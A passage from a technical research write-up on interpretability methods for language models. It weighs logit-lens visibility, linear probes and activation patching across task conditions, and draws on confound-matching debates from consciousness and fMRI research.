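| Lookup, then inference | +0.0387 | +0.0504 |
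| Inference, then lookup | +0.0991 | −0.0100 |

In the second order, the intermediate step is the report condition, which requires inferring the language but no lookup. Inference accounts for 111% of the effect and the lookup for −11%. If the two demands contributed independently, each would produce the same change in either order. Mazaheri found a similar conflict between the two orders on phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B but not on Gemma-4-31B.

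The report condition may exaggerate the conflict, because the model is about to produce the language's name there. Choosing the other order can't correct this, since the supplied-value condition may have the displacement problem. The results support the claim that needing the language raises its visibility on Qwen3.6-27B, but they don't measure the size of that effect apart from the lookup.

### Another variable and another wording

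The main effect also appears in Mazaheri's object-tracking task. With one swap, visibility on Qwen3.6-27B was 0.1792 higher in the flexible condition than in the control (interval 0.1625 to 0.1961), twice the effect in the language task. This result makes explanations specific to language names, such as an influence from the script of the passage, less likely. The version with three swaps was unusable, so the replication covers only one level of difficulty.

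On Qwen3.5-9B, which Mazaheri read with a separately fitted lens, the report condition and the control differed by 0.2931. This difference is weaker support for an effect of flexible use because the measured word is also the answer.

The wording of the instructions could also affect the result. The original instructions differ in length and end in different words, so the distance between the passage and the query position varies by condition. For a separate measurement of attention, Mazaheri rewrote four of the instructions so that each had 14 tokens and the last nine were identical. With these instructions, flexible minus control was 0.1091, with an interval of 0.0965 to 0.1217. Neither the length of the instruction nor the words just before the answer can therefore explain the effect. The other five tokens must still differ because they specify the task.

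### Matching performance in studies of awareness

Researchers who study conscious perception have worked on the same problem for longer. People usually identify a picture more accurately when they report seeing it, so a difference in brain activity between seen and unseen pictures may reflect better performance rather than awareness.

Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, addressed the confound by matching accuracy. They briefly showed people a square or a diamond, followed by a mask, a second shape that makes the first harder to see. People identified the target and said whether they had seen it. At two delays between target and mask, they were equally accurate but reported seeing the target at different rates. Brain scans showed that activity in many areas differed between correct and incorrect answers,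 but only activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex differed between the two delays.

This design resembles the comparison between the flexible condition and the control, in that accuracy is equal and the researchers test whether something else still differs. However, Morales and colleagues note that the share of targets people reported seeing differed by only about 10% between the delays, and that it is hard to see how the method would extend beyond masked shapes.

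Matching accuracy also required changing the stimulus, since the mask arrived at a different time. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco argue in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds* that researchers should match performance but probably can't do so without creating a difference somewhere else. One experiment they describe involved a patient who was subjectively blind in one half of the visual field. Researchers matched accuracy between the two halves by showing faint pictures on the sighted side and high-contrast ones on the blind side.

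Mazaheri's design avoids that trade because the table and passage are identical and only the instruction changes. But the model then has to compute something different for each instruction. A question about punctuation is as easy for Qwen3.6-27B as the lookup, but for different reasons.

Equal accuracy can hide such differences. In *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, 30 people had to detect an illusory triangle while electroencephalography (EEG) recorded electrical activity at the scalp. The researchers made the task harder either with a mask or by showing the triangle 200 to 300 milliseconds after another target, while attention was still occupied. They adjusted the mask's contrast until performance was the same in both conditions, but the recordings still pointed to distinct mechanisms.

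### Equal accuracy with unequal evidence

Accuracy and other measures also depend on different properties of the evidence. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco explain this with signal detection theory. Suppose the evidence is normally distributed around −1 for one picture and around 1 for another, with a standard deviation of 1. A person chooses the first picture if the evidence is below zero and the second if it is above zero, and feels confident if it is below −2 or above 2. That person would be right 84% of the time and confident 16% of the time.

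If both the averages and the standard deviation double but the thresholds stay where they were, the person is still right 84% of the time, because the signal-to-noise ratio is the same, but is now confident 52% of the time. Experiments have produced this pattern. In one described in the same chapter, people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. When there were more dots but the proportion moving together stayed the same, people were more confident but no more accurate.

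A lens score might rise with the absolute strength of a signal, as confidence does in this example, while accuracy depends on the ratio of signal to noise. Two conditions with an accuracy of 0.940 could then differ in visibility because one has a stronger signal and more noise. The internal states would really differ, but not necessarily because of flexible use.

Conditions matched for accuracy can still differ in response bias. In *Absolute and relative blindsight*, Balsdon and Azzopardi repeated Lau and Passingham's experiment and found that the effect disappeared when they tested performance with a forced choice designed to be free of bias, or when they varied how strict people were about reporting awareness. They conclude that the original effect reflects differences in response bias. Maniscalco and Lau replicated the behavioural result in 2016, so the disagreement is mainly about how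 to interpret it.

The placement of this threshold can also affect brain measures. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* manipulated how cautious people were about reporting awareness and found that greater caution inflated the measured effects of both conscious and unconscious processing.

A bias towards answering "no" could raise the score on Mazaheri's control. Such a bias would not help in the flexible condition, where each item pairs the languages with letters at random. The number of passages with and without a question mark, and the accuracy for each group, would show whether the control's score comes from reading the passages or from a default answer.

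Eric Schwitzgebel raises a more basic objection to matching in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, where he questions whether signal strength, or the capacity to perform a task, is a confound at all. A variable is a confound only if it is separate from the effect under study. If a strong signal is part of how people become aware of something, matching signal strength removes some of the effect the researchers wanted to find.

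A language model may likewise answer the lookup correctly because it has brought the language into a form that the lens can detect. Accuracy would then be a result of visibility, and matching tasks or items on accuracy would make the difference in visibility look too small. A null result at matched accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one. An unmatched comparison still isn't safe, since the gap could also have other causes.

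### Difficulty and brain decoding

A similar confound can affect studies that train classifiers on brain activity, even when average performance is equal across conditions. In a typical experiment, people apply one of two rules, and researchers test whether a classifier can identify the rule from the pattern of activity in a brain region. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, showed that the classifier may be detecting difficulty instead.

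Suppose that five of ten participants answer 50 milliseconds faster with rule A and the other five answer 50 milliseconds faster with rule B. On average, the rules are equally hard, and any difference in activity that varies with reaction time averages out across the group. But the researchers train a separate classifier for each person, and it can use a difference in either direction. If each classifier identifies the rule 60% of the time, the group average is 60%, not the 50% expected by chance.

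In Todd and colleagues' own data, classifiers appeared to find the rules in prefrontal cortex, but the result disappeared when the researchers regressed out each person's reaction-time differences. According to Discover Magazine's *fMRI more voxels more problems*, Todd and colleagues object only to the further claim that a region represents a particular kind of information, not to the claim that its activity predicts behaviour.

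Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, tried two ways of removing reaction time from another data set and found that doing so had a negligible effect on how well they could decode the rules. They accept that the method's sensitivity makes it less specific, but don't think this justifies returning to a less sensitive one.

The two results are compatible because the size of the confound depends on how much each person's reaction time differs between the rules and on whether the region responds to that difference. Later work supports both results. *Effect of task difficulty on blood-oxygen-level-dependent signal* made the direction of moving dots harder to judge and found that the change in difficulty was detectable in activity patterns within all seven visual areas, but not in their average activity. In *Hierarchical Representation of Multistep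 Tasks in Multiple-Demand and Default Mode Networks*, however, adding reaction time to the analysis did not change the main findings. The same was true for representations of reward and difficulty in *Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with metacognition*.

Overall accuracy is 0.940 in each condition, but the flexible task may still be harder for some passages and the control harder for others. This affects the flexible-minus-control difference in visibility less than it would affect a classifier. Each item contributes a signed difference, so the effects of difficulty on visibility tend to cancel, whereas a probe trained to tell the two conditions apart could use difficulty in both directions.

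Overall accuracy may also hide differences between languages. In principle, all 12 of the model's mistakes in the flexible condition could be on Finnish and Estonian passages, while its 12 mistakes in the control are spread over all twenty languages. Overall accuracy would then be the same in both conditions, but accuracy on a given language might differ.

A language model passes every answer through the same number of layers, so it has no direct counterpart to reaction time. The nearest equivalent under forced choice is probably the score of the right answer minus the score of the best wrong one. Like reaction time, this margin varies among correct trials, so it could reveal a difference in difficulty that accuracy misses. For example, a model might be right on the same 188 items in two conditions, but by a wider margin in one. Adjusting for the margin would carry the risk described above,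 since a large margin may result from the language being visible.

### A reporting procedure

These cases suggest a procedure for comparing visibility between two conditions. Mazaheri's accuracy check and separate chance floors supply part of it.

1. Before measuring visibility, choose the conditions, the scoring rule and the largest accuracy gap that will be acceptable. The limit should follow from the mixture formula. If the smallest visibility difference of interest is 0.05 and correct and wrong trials are unlikely to differ by more than 0.20, a gap of 0.10 could produce a false difference of 0.02.
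2. Report the accuracy of each condition with its chance floor, before and after the adjustment for guessing. Exclude a condition in which the model is near or below its floor, and mark any that are at the ceiling.
3. Require the whole interval for the accuracy gap to lie within the limit. An interval that merely includes zero isn't enough, since a small sample will usually produce one. With 200 items and an accuracy of 0.940, the interval extends 0.045 in each direction, and reducing that to 0.02 would take about 1,000 items.
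4. Report visibility over all trials, and also separately for correct and wrong ones. The separate averages are not a correction, but they replace the guess of 0.20 in the first step with a measurement.
5. Break accuracy down by language and by right answer, and report the average forced-choice margin, to reveal differences that the overall accuracy hides.
6. If the gap exceeds the limit, publish the numbers but draw no conclusion from the visibility difference, however large it is.

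The table uses a limit of 0.10 for Mazaheri's language task. For the last three models, the flexible-minus-control difference is the sum of the two visibility differences reported above.

| Comparison | Model | Accuracy gap | Visibility difference (R_z) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible minus control | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.000 | 0.0891 | Yes |
| | Gemma-4-31B | −0.030 | 0.0270 | Yes |
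| | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.070 | 0.0638 | No |
| | Phi-4 | −0.475 | 0.2207 | No |
| Flexible minus supplied | Qwen3.6-27B | −0.060 | 0.0504 | Yes |
| | Gemma-4-31B | −0.030 | 0.0855 | Yes |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.390 | 0.0346 | No |
| | Phi-4 | −0.345 | 0.0429 | No |

Llama-3.1-8B fails the comparison with the control because of the third step. Its gap of 0.070 is within the limit, but with 200 items the interval extends to about 0.16. Adjusting for guessing also reverses the gap, turning accuracies of 0.610 and 0.680 into 0.48 and 0.36.

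The accuracy gap between the flexible and automatic conditions would exceed the limit on every model, ranging from 0.205 to 0.610. Only the comparison between the flexible condition and the control on Qwen3.6-27B would meet a stricter limit of 0.05.

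## Is a less visible variable also less present or less used?

When Mazaheri compared two conditions with equal accuracy, the language's name still ranked lower under the lens in the control than in the flexible condition. The state at the query position might contain less information about the language when the question is about a question mark, or it might contain the information in a form the lens doesn't detect. In either case, the rank doesn't show how much the model's answer depends on the language. Availability and use each need to be measured separately from visibility.

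| Evidence | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The word for z ranks high under the lens | The state tends to make the model produce that word | Whether this answer depends on it |
| A probe predicts z from the state | The state contains information about z, or about something that goes with z | Whether the model uses that information |
| Replacing part of a state changes the lens rank | That part carries information about z that the lens can detect | Whether the answer depends on it |
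| Replacing or removing part of a state changes the answer | The answer depends on what the researcher changed | Whether z or something else in the same part caused the change |

*Representation Without Control* (2026) similarly separates the standards of evidence. In its experiments on the language model Gemma, a linear readout could decode a condition from the model's states, but steering those states did not let the researchers control the behaviour.

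### Is the language still present in the control?

Mazaheri trained a single linear probe on states from the automatic, report, flexible and control conditions together. On passages left out of the training data for every condition, the probe's accuracy ranged from 0.575 in the control condition to 0.808 in the report condition.

Random guessing among the twenty languages would give an accuracy of 0.05, but the procedure also selects the layer where the probe works best, which can raise the accuracy by chance. Mazaheri therefore repeated the whole procedure with shuffled labels and got an accuracy of 0.090. The probe's accuracy in the control is more than six times this baseline, so the query position contains information about the language even when the question doesn't require it.

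However, the floor from shuffled labels is probably too low for these prompts. Every prompt has a table of four languages that includes the right one, so a probe that detected only which languages were in the table would be right about 25% of the time. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between the table and the right answer, so that floor doesn't account for this shortcut. The table alone can't explain an accuracy of 0.575, but the margin over a suitable floor may be much smaller than the margin over the shuffled-label floor.

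*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that would address this kind of shortcut. Its probes predict whether transplanting a state from a written chain of reasoning will help a model answer directly. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than this control's by an average of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. In the language task, an equivalent control would label each passage with a random language from its own table.

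Presence and visibility both rose when the model had to name the language. The probe's accuracy was 0.233 higher in this report condition than in the control, so the result also doesn't show that the language is equally available in every condition. Part of that increase may come from the model preparing to produce the name.

### Do the conditions share a format?

A joint probe can succeed even if the model encodes the language differently in each condition. Suppose the model encodes the language along direction u in the report condition and along a different direction v in the control. A probe trained on labelled examples from both conditions could measure u + v and work in both. A stricter test is to train the probe on one condition and apply it to another.

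Mazaheri did this and found weak transfer in most cases. Accuracy improved after centring, which subtracts each condition's average state from all its states.

| Training condition | Test condition | Raw accuracy | Accuracy after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Flexible | 0.625 | 0.825 |
| Flexible | Report | 0.525 | 0.750 |
| Control | Automatic | 0.213 | 0.675 |
| Control | Flexible | 0.175 | 0.625 |
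| Control | Report | 0.163 | 0.613 |
| Report | Automatic | 0.175 | 0.600 |

The four weakest raw results are all below the 0.25 that a probe could achieve from the table alone. But raw transfer can fail for a simple reason. If an instruction adds the same vector d to every state, the probe's score for language k changes by

w_k · d

where w_k is the probe's row for that language. If this adds 3 to the score for Turkish and nothing to the others, the probe may answer "Turkish" for most passages, even if the differences between passages are intact. Centring removes d.

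After centring, a probe trained only on control states identified the language in 62.5% of flexible states. This suggests that the two conditions share much of their format. But Mazaheri added centring after seeing the raw results, so the centred result is weaker evidence than one from an analysis chosen in advance. The joint probe didn't use centring, so this doesn't affect its result.

Noël (2026) found in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* that probe directions vary with the prompt. Noël built directions that distinguish prompts announcing an evaluation from prompts that look like ordinary use. Directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but with different wordings the similarity fell to about 0.37. This makes poor raw transfer between Mazaheri's instructions less surprising, though the low similarity doesn't apply directly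 to them, because Noël's wordings define the concept itself, whereas Mazaheri's instructions leave the passage's language unchanged.

### What does high probe accuracy leave open?

A probe may learn the task from its training labels instead of revealing something the model has already computed. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on the states of ELMo, an early neural language model. One task was to identify parts of speech. The other was a control task, in which each word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these tags only by memorising them word by word.

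A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A more powerful probe, a multi-layer perceptron, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity. Selectivity was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the perceptron, so the perceptron's high accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the ranking of two sets of states. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Differences in availability between the control and report conditions could likewise depend partly on how easily the probe learns from each set of states.

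*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to using control tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere. A probe can best solve such a task by memorising the tags, so the task is a poor match for the linguistic one. Mazaheri's shuffled labels have a different limitation. The test passages are new, so memorising random labels for the training passages gives no advantage, and the shuffled floor measures luck and layer selection rather than the probe's capacity to memorise.

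Even a selective probe may measure a mixture of properties. Suppose a probe should score whether a restaurant review praises the service, but its score is

service + 0.5 × food

where each opinion is 1 if positive and 0 if negative. Reviews that praise the service score at least 1, and the others score at most 0.5. The probe separates the two groups perfectly, yet changing only the opinion of the food changes its score.

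In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) found such mixtures in practice. He trained probes on reviews in which opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time. In probes on Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically as accurate as the best, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between the scores for good and bad service. Training on reviews in which the two opinions were unrelated removed most of this systematic effect.

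Mazaheri's passages avoid one such correlation, between topic and language, because they come from a collection with the same sentences in every language. Script is harder to separate from language, since a probe could recognise a Korean passage by its script alone. Testing only Finnish, Spanish, Swedish and Turkish, which share the Latin alphabet, would make script a less useful cue.

High accuracy also doesn't reveal how much of a state a variable accounts for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the usual direction of probing. Their encoding probe predicts the model's state from known features, such as the speaker and the speech sounds in a recording. They then remove one feature, refit the probe and measure the increase in unexplained variance:

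unexplained variance = 1 − R²

where R² is the share of the variation in the states that the probe predicts. If the share is 0.60 with all features and 0.55 without the speaker, the speaker contributes 0.05 beyond the others.

In the speech model wav2vec2-base, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But when an encoding probe reconstructed the model's representations from variables including these two, removing speech sounds increased the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker did. In a version of the model trained to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from the top layers, although speech sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction.

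For the language task, an encoding probe could include the passage's language, the four languages in the table and the instruction as separate features. It would then estimate how much the passage's language contributes in each condition after accounting for the table. Shen and colleagues caution that the method is observational, so it can't show whether the model uses a feature.

### How does the language reach the query position?

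To find out which parts of the model bring the language to the end of the prompt, Mazaheri used activation patching. The procedure takes an internal result from one run and inserts it into another. For a Spanish target passage and a Turkish donor passage, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the Turkish prompt and save the output of one component at the end of the prompt.
2. Run the model on the Spanish prompt, but replace that component's output with the saved one.
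3. Let the later layers run, and use the lens three to five layers above the replacement to measure how far "Turkish" has risen.

The component can be an attention output, an MLP output or the whole residual stream after a layer. The table gives the average change in L_z, the logarithmic rank, for the donor's language in the flexible condition.

| Layer | Residual stream | Attention output | MLP output |
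|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.063 | 0.002 | −0.001 |
| 33 | −0.021 | 0.010 | −0.009 |
| 36 | 0.437 | 0.104 | −0.044 |
| 39 | 1.908 | 1.618 | −0.400 |
| 42 | 1.596 | −0.011 | −0.086 |
| 45 | 1.062 | 0.006 | 0.000 |

At layer 39, replacing the attention output produces 85% of the effect of replacing the whole stream. At layer 42, replacing the attention output has almost no effect, but replacing the whole stream still has a large one. This suggests that attention writes the language into the stream mainly at layer 39 and the stream then carries it to later layers. None of the MLP outputs that Mazaheri tested in this band made the donor's language more visible.

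The amount that attention carried depended on the instruction, which is more informative than attention being the carrier, since that was expected. In the flexible condition, replacing the stream at layer 39 had an effect 30.3 times as large as the biggest effect below the band. In the control, the ratio was only 4.2. Replacing the attention output at layer 39 changed L_z by 1.610 in the flexible condition, which improved the rank by a factor of about 41. In the control, it changed L_z by 0.098, which improved the rank by a factor of about 1.25.

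The small effect in the control doesn't contradict the joint probe's findings. The lens measures the result of the patch, so it could miss information that attention carries in another form. The probe can also use differences between states that are too faint to change the lens's ranking much.

Mazaheri also ran a version without the lens. If the Spanish prompt's table pairs Turkish with Z, inserting the state from the Turkish prompt should make the model answer Z, even if the Turkish prompt pairs Turkish with a different letter. Replacing the stream at the last twelve tokens had no such effect up to layer 33. At layer 39, the model chose the predicted letter more often than each of the other wrong letters, by 0.300 to 0.400 across three ways of pairing the prompts. The model was therefore applying the receiving prompt's table to the inserted language.

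The same patch lowered accuracy to 0.553. Some loss is inevitable because the patch succeeds by replacing the right answer with a predicted wrong one. By layer 48, accuracy was about 0.2 and the patch was replacing most of the model's computation of the answer, so Mazaheri doesn't count the later effects as evidence that the language was transferred. On Gemma-4-31B, the clearest result came at layer 37 of 62, a similar relative depth.

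The experiments don't show how information about the language gets from the passage to the query position. Replacing the passage's last twelve tokens raised the visibility of the donor's language at the query position by at most 0.0025. Twelve tokens may be too few to have a larger effect, since the rest of the passage still indicates the original language.

### Transplanting attention between tasks

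In a further screen, Mazaheri moved component outputs between the automatic and flexible conditions. Inserting the flexible run's attention output at layer 39 into the automatic run raised visibility by 0.0517 (interval 0.0336 to 0.0715). Inserting the automatic run's output into the flexible run lowered visibility by 0.0270 (interval 0.0188 to 0.0369). Of the 52 components in the screen, only the layer 39 attention output had clear effects in opposite directions.

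The screen was exploratory, and Mazaheri did not correct the intervals for the number of components. If no component had an effect and the two directions were independent, about 0.07 components out of 52 would be expected to pass this test by chance. Pure chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although results from related components aren't independent. The raw effect was also slightly larger on items not used to choose layer 39 (0.0572) than on items that were (0.0440).

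A more serious problem is the accuracy gap between the automatic and flexible conditions. The transplanted output could raise visibility because the flexible task requires more information about the language, or because the flexible run more often produced a usable answer. The screen is evidence that attention at layer 39 contributes to the difference in visibility, but it can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show whether the transplant improves the continuation.

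### Does greater visibility mean greater use?

Mazaheri tested this at layer 39 by comparing the effects of replacing the whole residual stream, the attention output, and the output of one of the layer's 24 parallel attention heads, using the same 80 pairs of prompts each time.

| Replaced part | Change in L_z for the donor's language | Change in the answer margin | Pairs in which the model newly chose the predicted letter |
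|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 1.83 | 2.56 | 29 of 80 |
| Attention output | 1.68 | 0.44 | 1 of 80 |
| One attention head | 1.63 | 0.35 | 0 of 80 |

The answer margin is the score of the letter for the donor's language minus the average score of the other wrong letters. The three changes in visibility are within 12% of one another, but the effects on the answer differ by a factor of 7.4. A researcher with only the lens scores would have concluded that the three parts mattered about equally.

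Replacing the whole stream inserts the donor's information and removes much of the target's. Replacing only the attention output leaves the rest of the stream in place, and later layers may still rely on it. This explanation is an inference, but it is consistent with another result: replacing all 14 attention and MLP outputs from layers 36 to 42 together also failed to reproduce the stream's effect on the answer.

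Across individual pairs, the change in rank was weakly correlated with the change in the answer (0.27 for the stream, 0.18 for the attention output and 0.08 for the head). These results come from one layer and one way of pairing the prompts, so the factor of 7.4 may not apply elsewhere. They do show that a given change in rank doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the answer.

Removing information gives a similar result. Mazaheri replaced the stream at layer 39 with an average over other items from the same condition. Accuracy fell by 0.600 in the report condition and 0.120 in the flexible condition, although visibility exceeded the control by similar amounts in both. In the control, accuracy rose by 0.080. Setting the stream to zero instead reduced accuracy by 0.440 in the report condition, 0.640 in the flexible condition and 0.500 in the control, so which of the two language tasks loses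 more accuracy depends on the removal method.

The lens direction contributes to the answer. When Mazaheri removed the lens vector for the donor's language from the inserted stream at layer 39, the rate of the predicted answer fell by between 0.113 and 0.193. Removing an equally large random component had almost no effect. Removing the lens vector still left at least half the original effect, so other information in the stream must also have mattered.

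*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports stronger evidence that Claude uses the visible part. Gurnee and colleagues used two-step questions and built a vector for each unstated intermediate concept from prompts that implied it. They split each vector into a visible part, which 25 lens vectors could rebuild, and a remainder. The visible part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping it for the visible part of another concept's vector changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they kept the remainder swap from altering the concept's lens coordinates, its success rate fell to 6%.

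A probe can therefore use a large part of a state that the lens doesn't show, while the answer depends mainly on the small visible part. This helps explain how availability could stay high when visibility is low. These questions all required the intermediate concept, so it doesn't follow that every visible concept affects the answer.

Other studies have found the same difference between what a probe detects and what affects behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Only about 12% of the features most closely aligned with the probe were also among those the model's true/false answer was most sensitive to.

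They then removed 16 features at a time. Removing features shared by both groups reversed 13.0% of the model's answers, compared with 6.1% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1.0% for random ones. But removing the probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's own score, changing it by a relative amount of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the shared features.

A probe score above the shuffled-label control doesn't show that a model uses the variable. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a direction in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a probe score of 0.632, clearly above its shuffled control, but removing it did not change the measured behaviour. In another model, removing a direction with a score of 0.778 reduced how often the model changed its answer by 4.8 percentage points. The paper doesn't propose a general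 threshold because it compares only three models.

A model may also use a variable that a particular probe recovers poorly, so poor recovery is weak evidence that the variable has no role. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the objects' tokens, but replacing those tokens did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

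### Why do the two language experiments seem to disagree?

In Claude, the language's name was about equally visible in all four tasks, but in Qwen3.6-27B, visibility varied with the task. The studies differ in almost everything else that could affect this comparison.

| | Claude experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Tokens across the prompt | The query position |
| Visibility score | Whether the name is in the top 3 | The name's rank, averaged over layers |
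| Main comparison | Four tasks that involve the passage's language | The flexible task and a question about punctuation |
| Language names in the prompt | None | Four, in the lookup table |
| Sample | 8 passages | 200 items |

The choice of baseline alone may explain the difference. If a language becomes visible whenever a task uses it, Claude should show similar visibility in all four tasks, and Qwen should show more in the flexible condition than in the control. The two results conflict only if Qwen's automatic condition, which also uses the language, has lower visibility for a reason other than its low accuracy. The printed Korean item and the transplant between tasks are weak evidence of lower visibility in that condition, but neither compares conditions at matched accuracy.

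Counting positions could also hide a real difference. Suppose the name is in the top 3 at 20 passage tokens in both tasks, and also at the query position in the flexible task. The counts would be almost equal, 21 for the flexible task and 20 for the automatic one, even though the name is visible at the query position only in the flexible task.

The studies agree more closely on use. In Claude, the swap affected the tasks differently even though their visibility was similar. In Qwen, the three replacements had similar effects on visibility but different effects on the answer. The sizes of these effects aren't comparable between the models, because the swap in Claude exchanged two lens coordinates while the replacements in Qwen inserted a component's entire output.

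To settle the disagreement, researchers could apply both visibility scores to the same states in one model and report results separately for the passage and the query position. They would need passages that the model continues correctly when it writes a full sentence, so that the automatic and flexible conditions have similar accuracy. If the top-3 count stayed level while the rank at the query position rose in the flexible condition, the studies would probably differ because of their measurements rather than their models.
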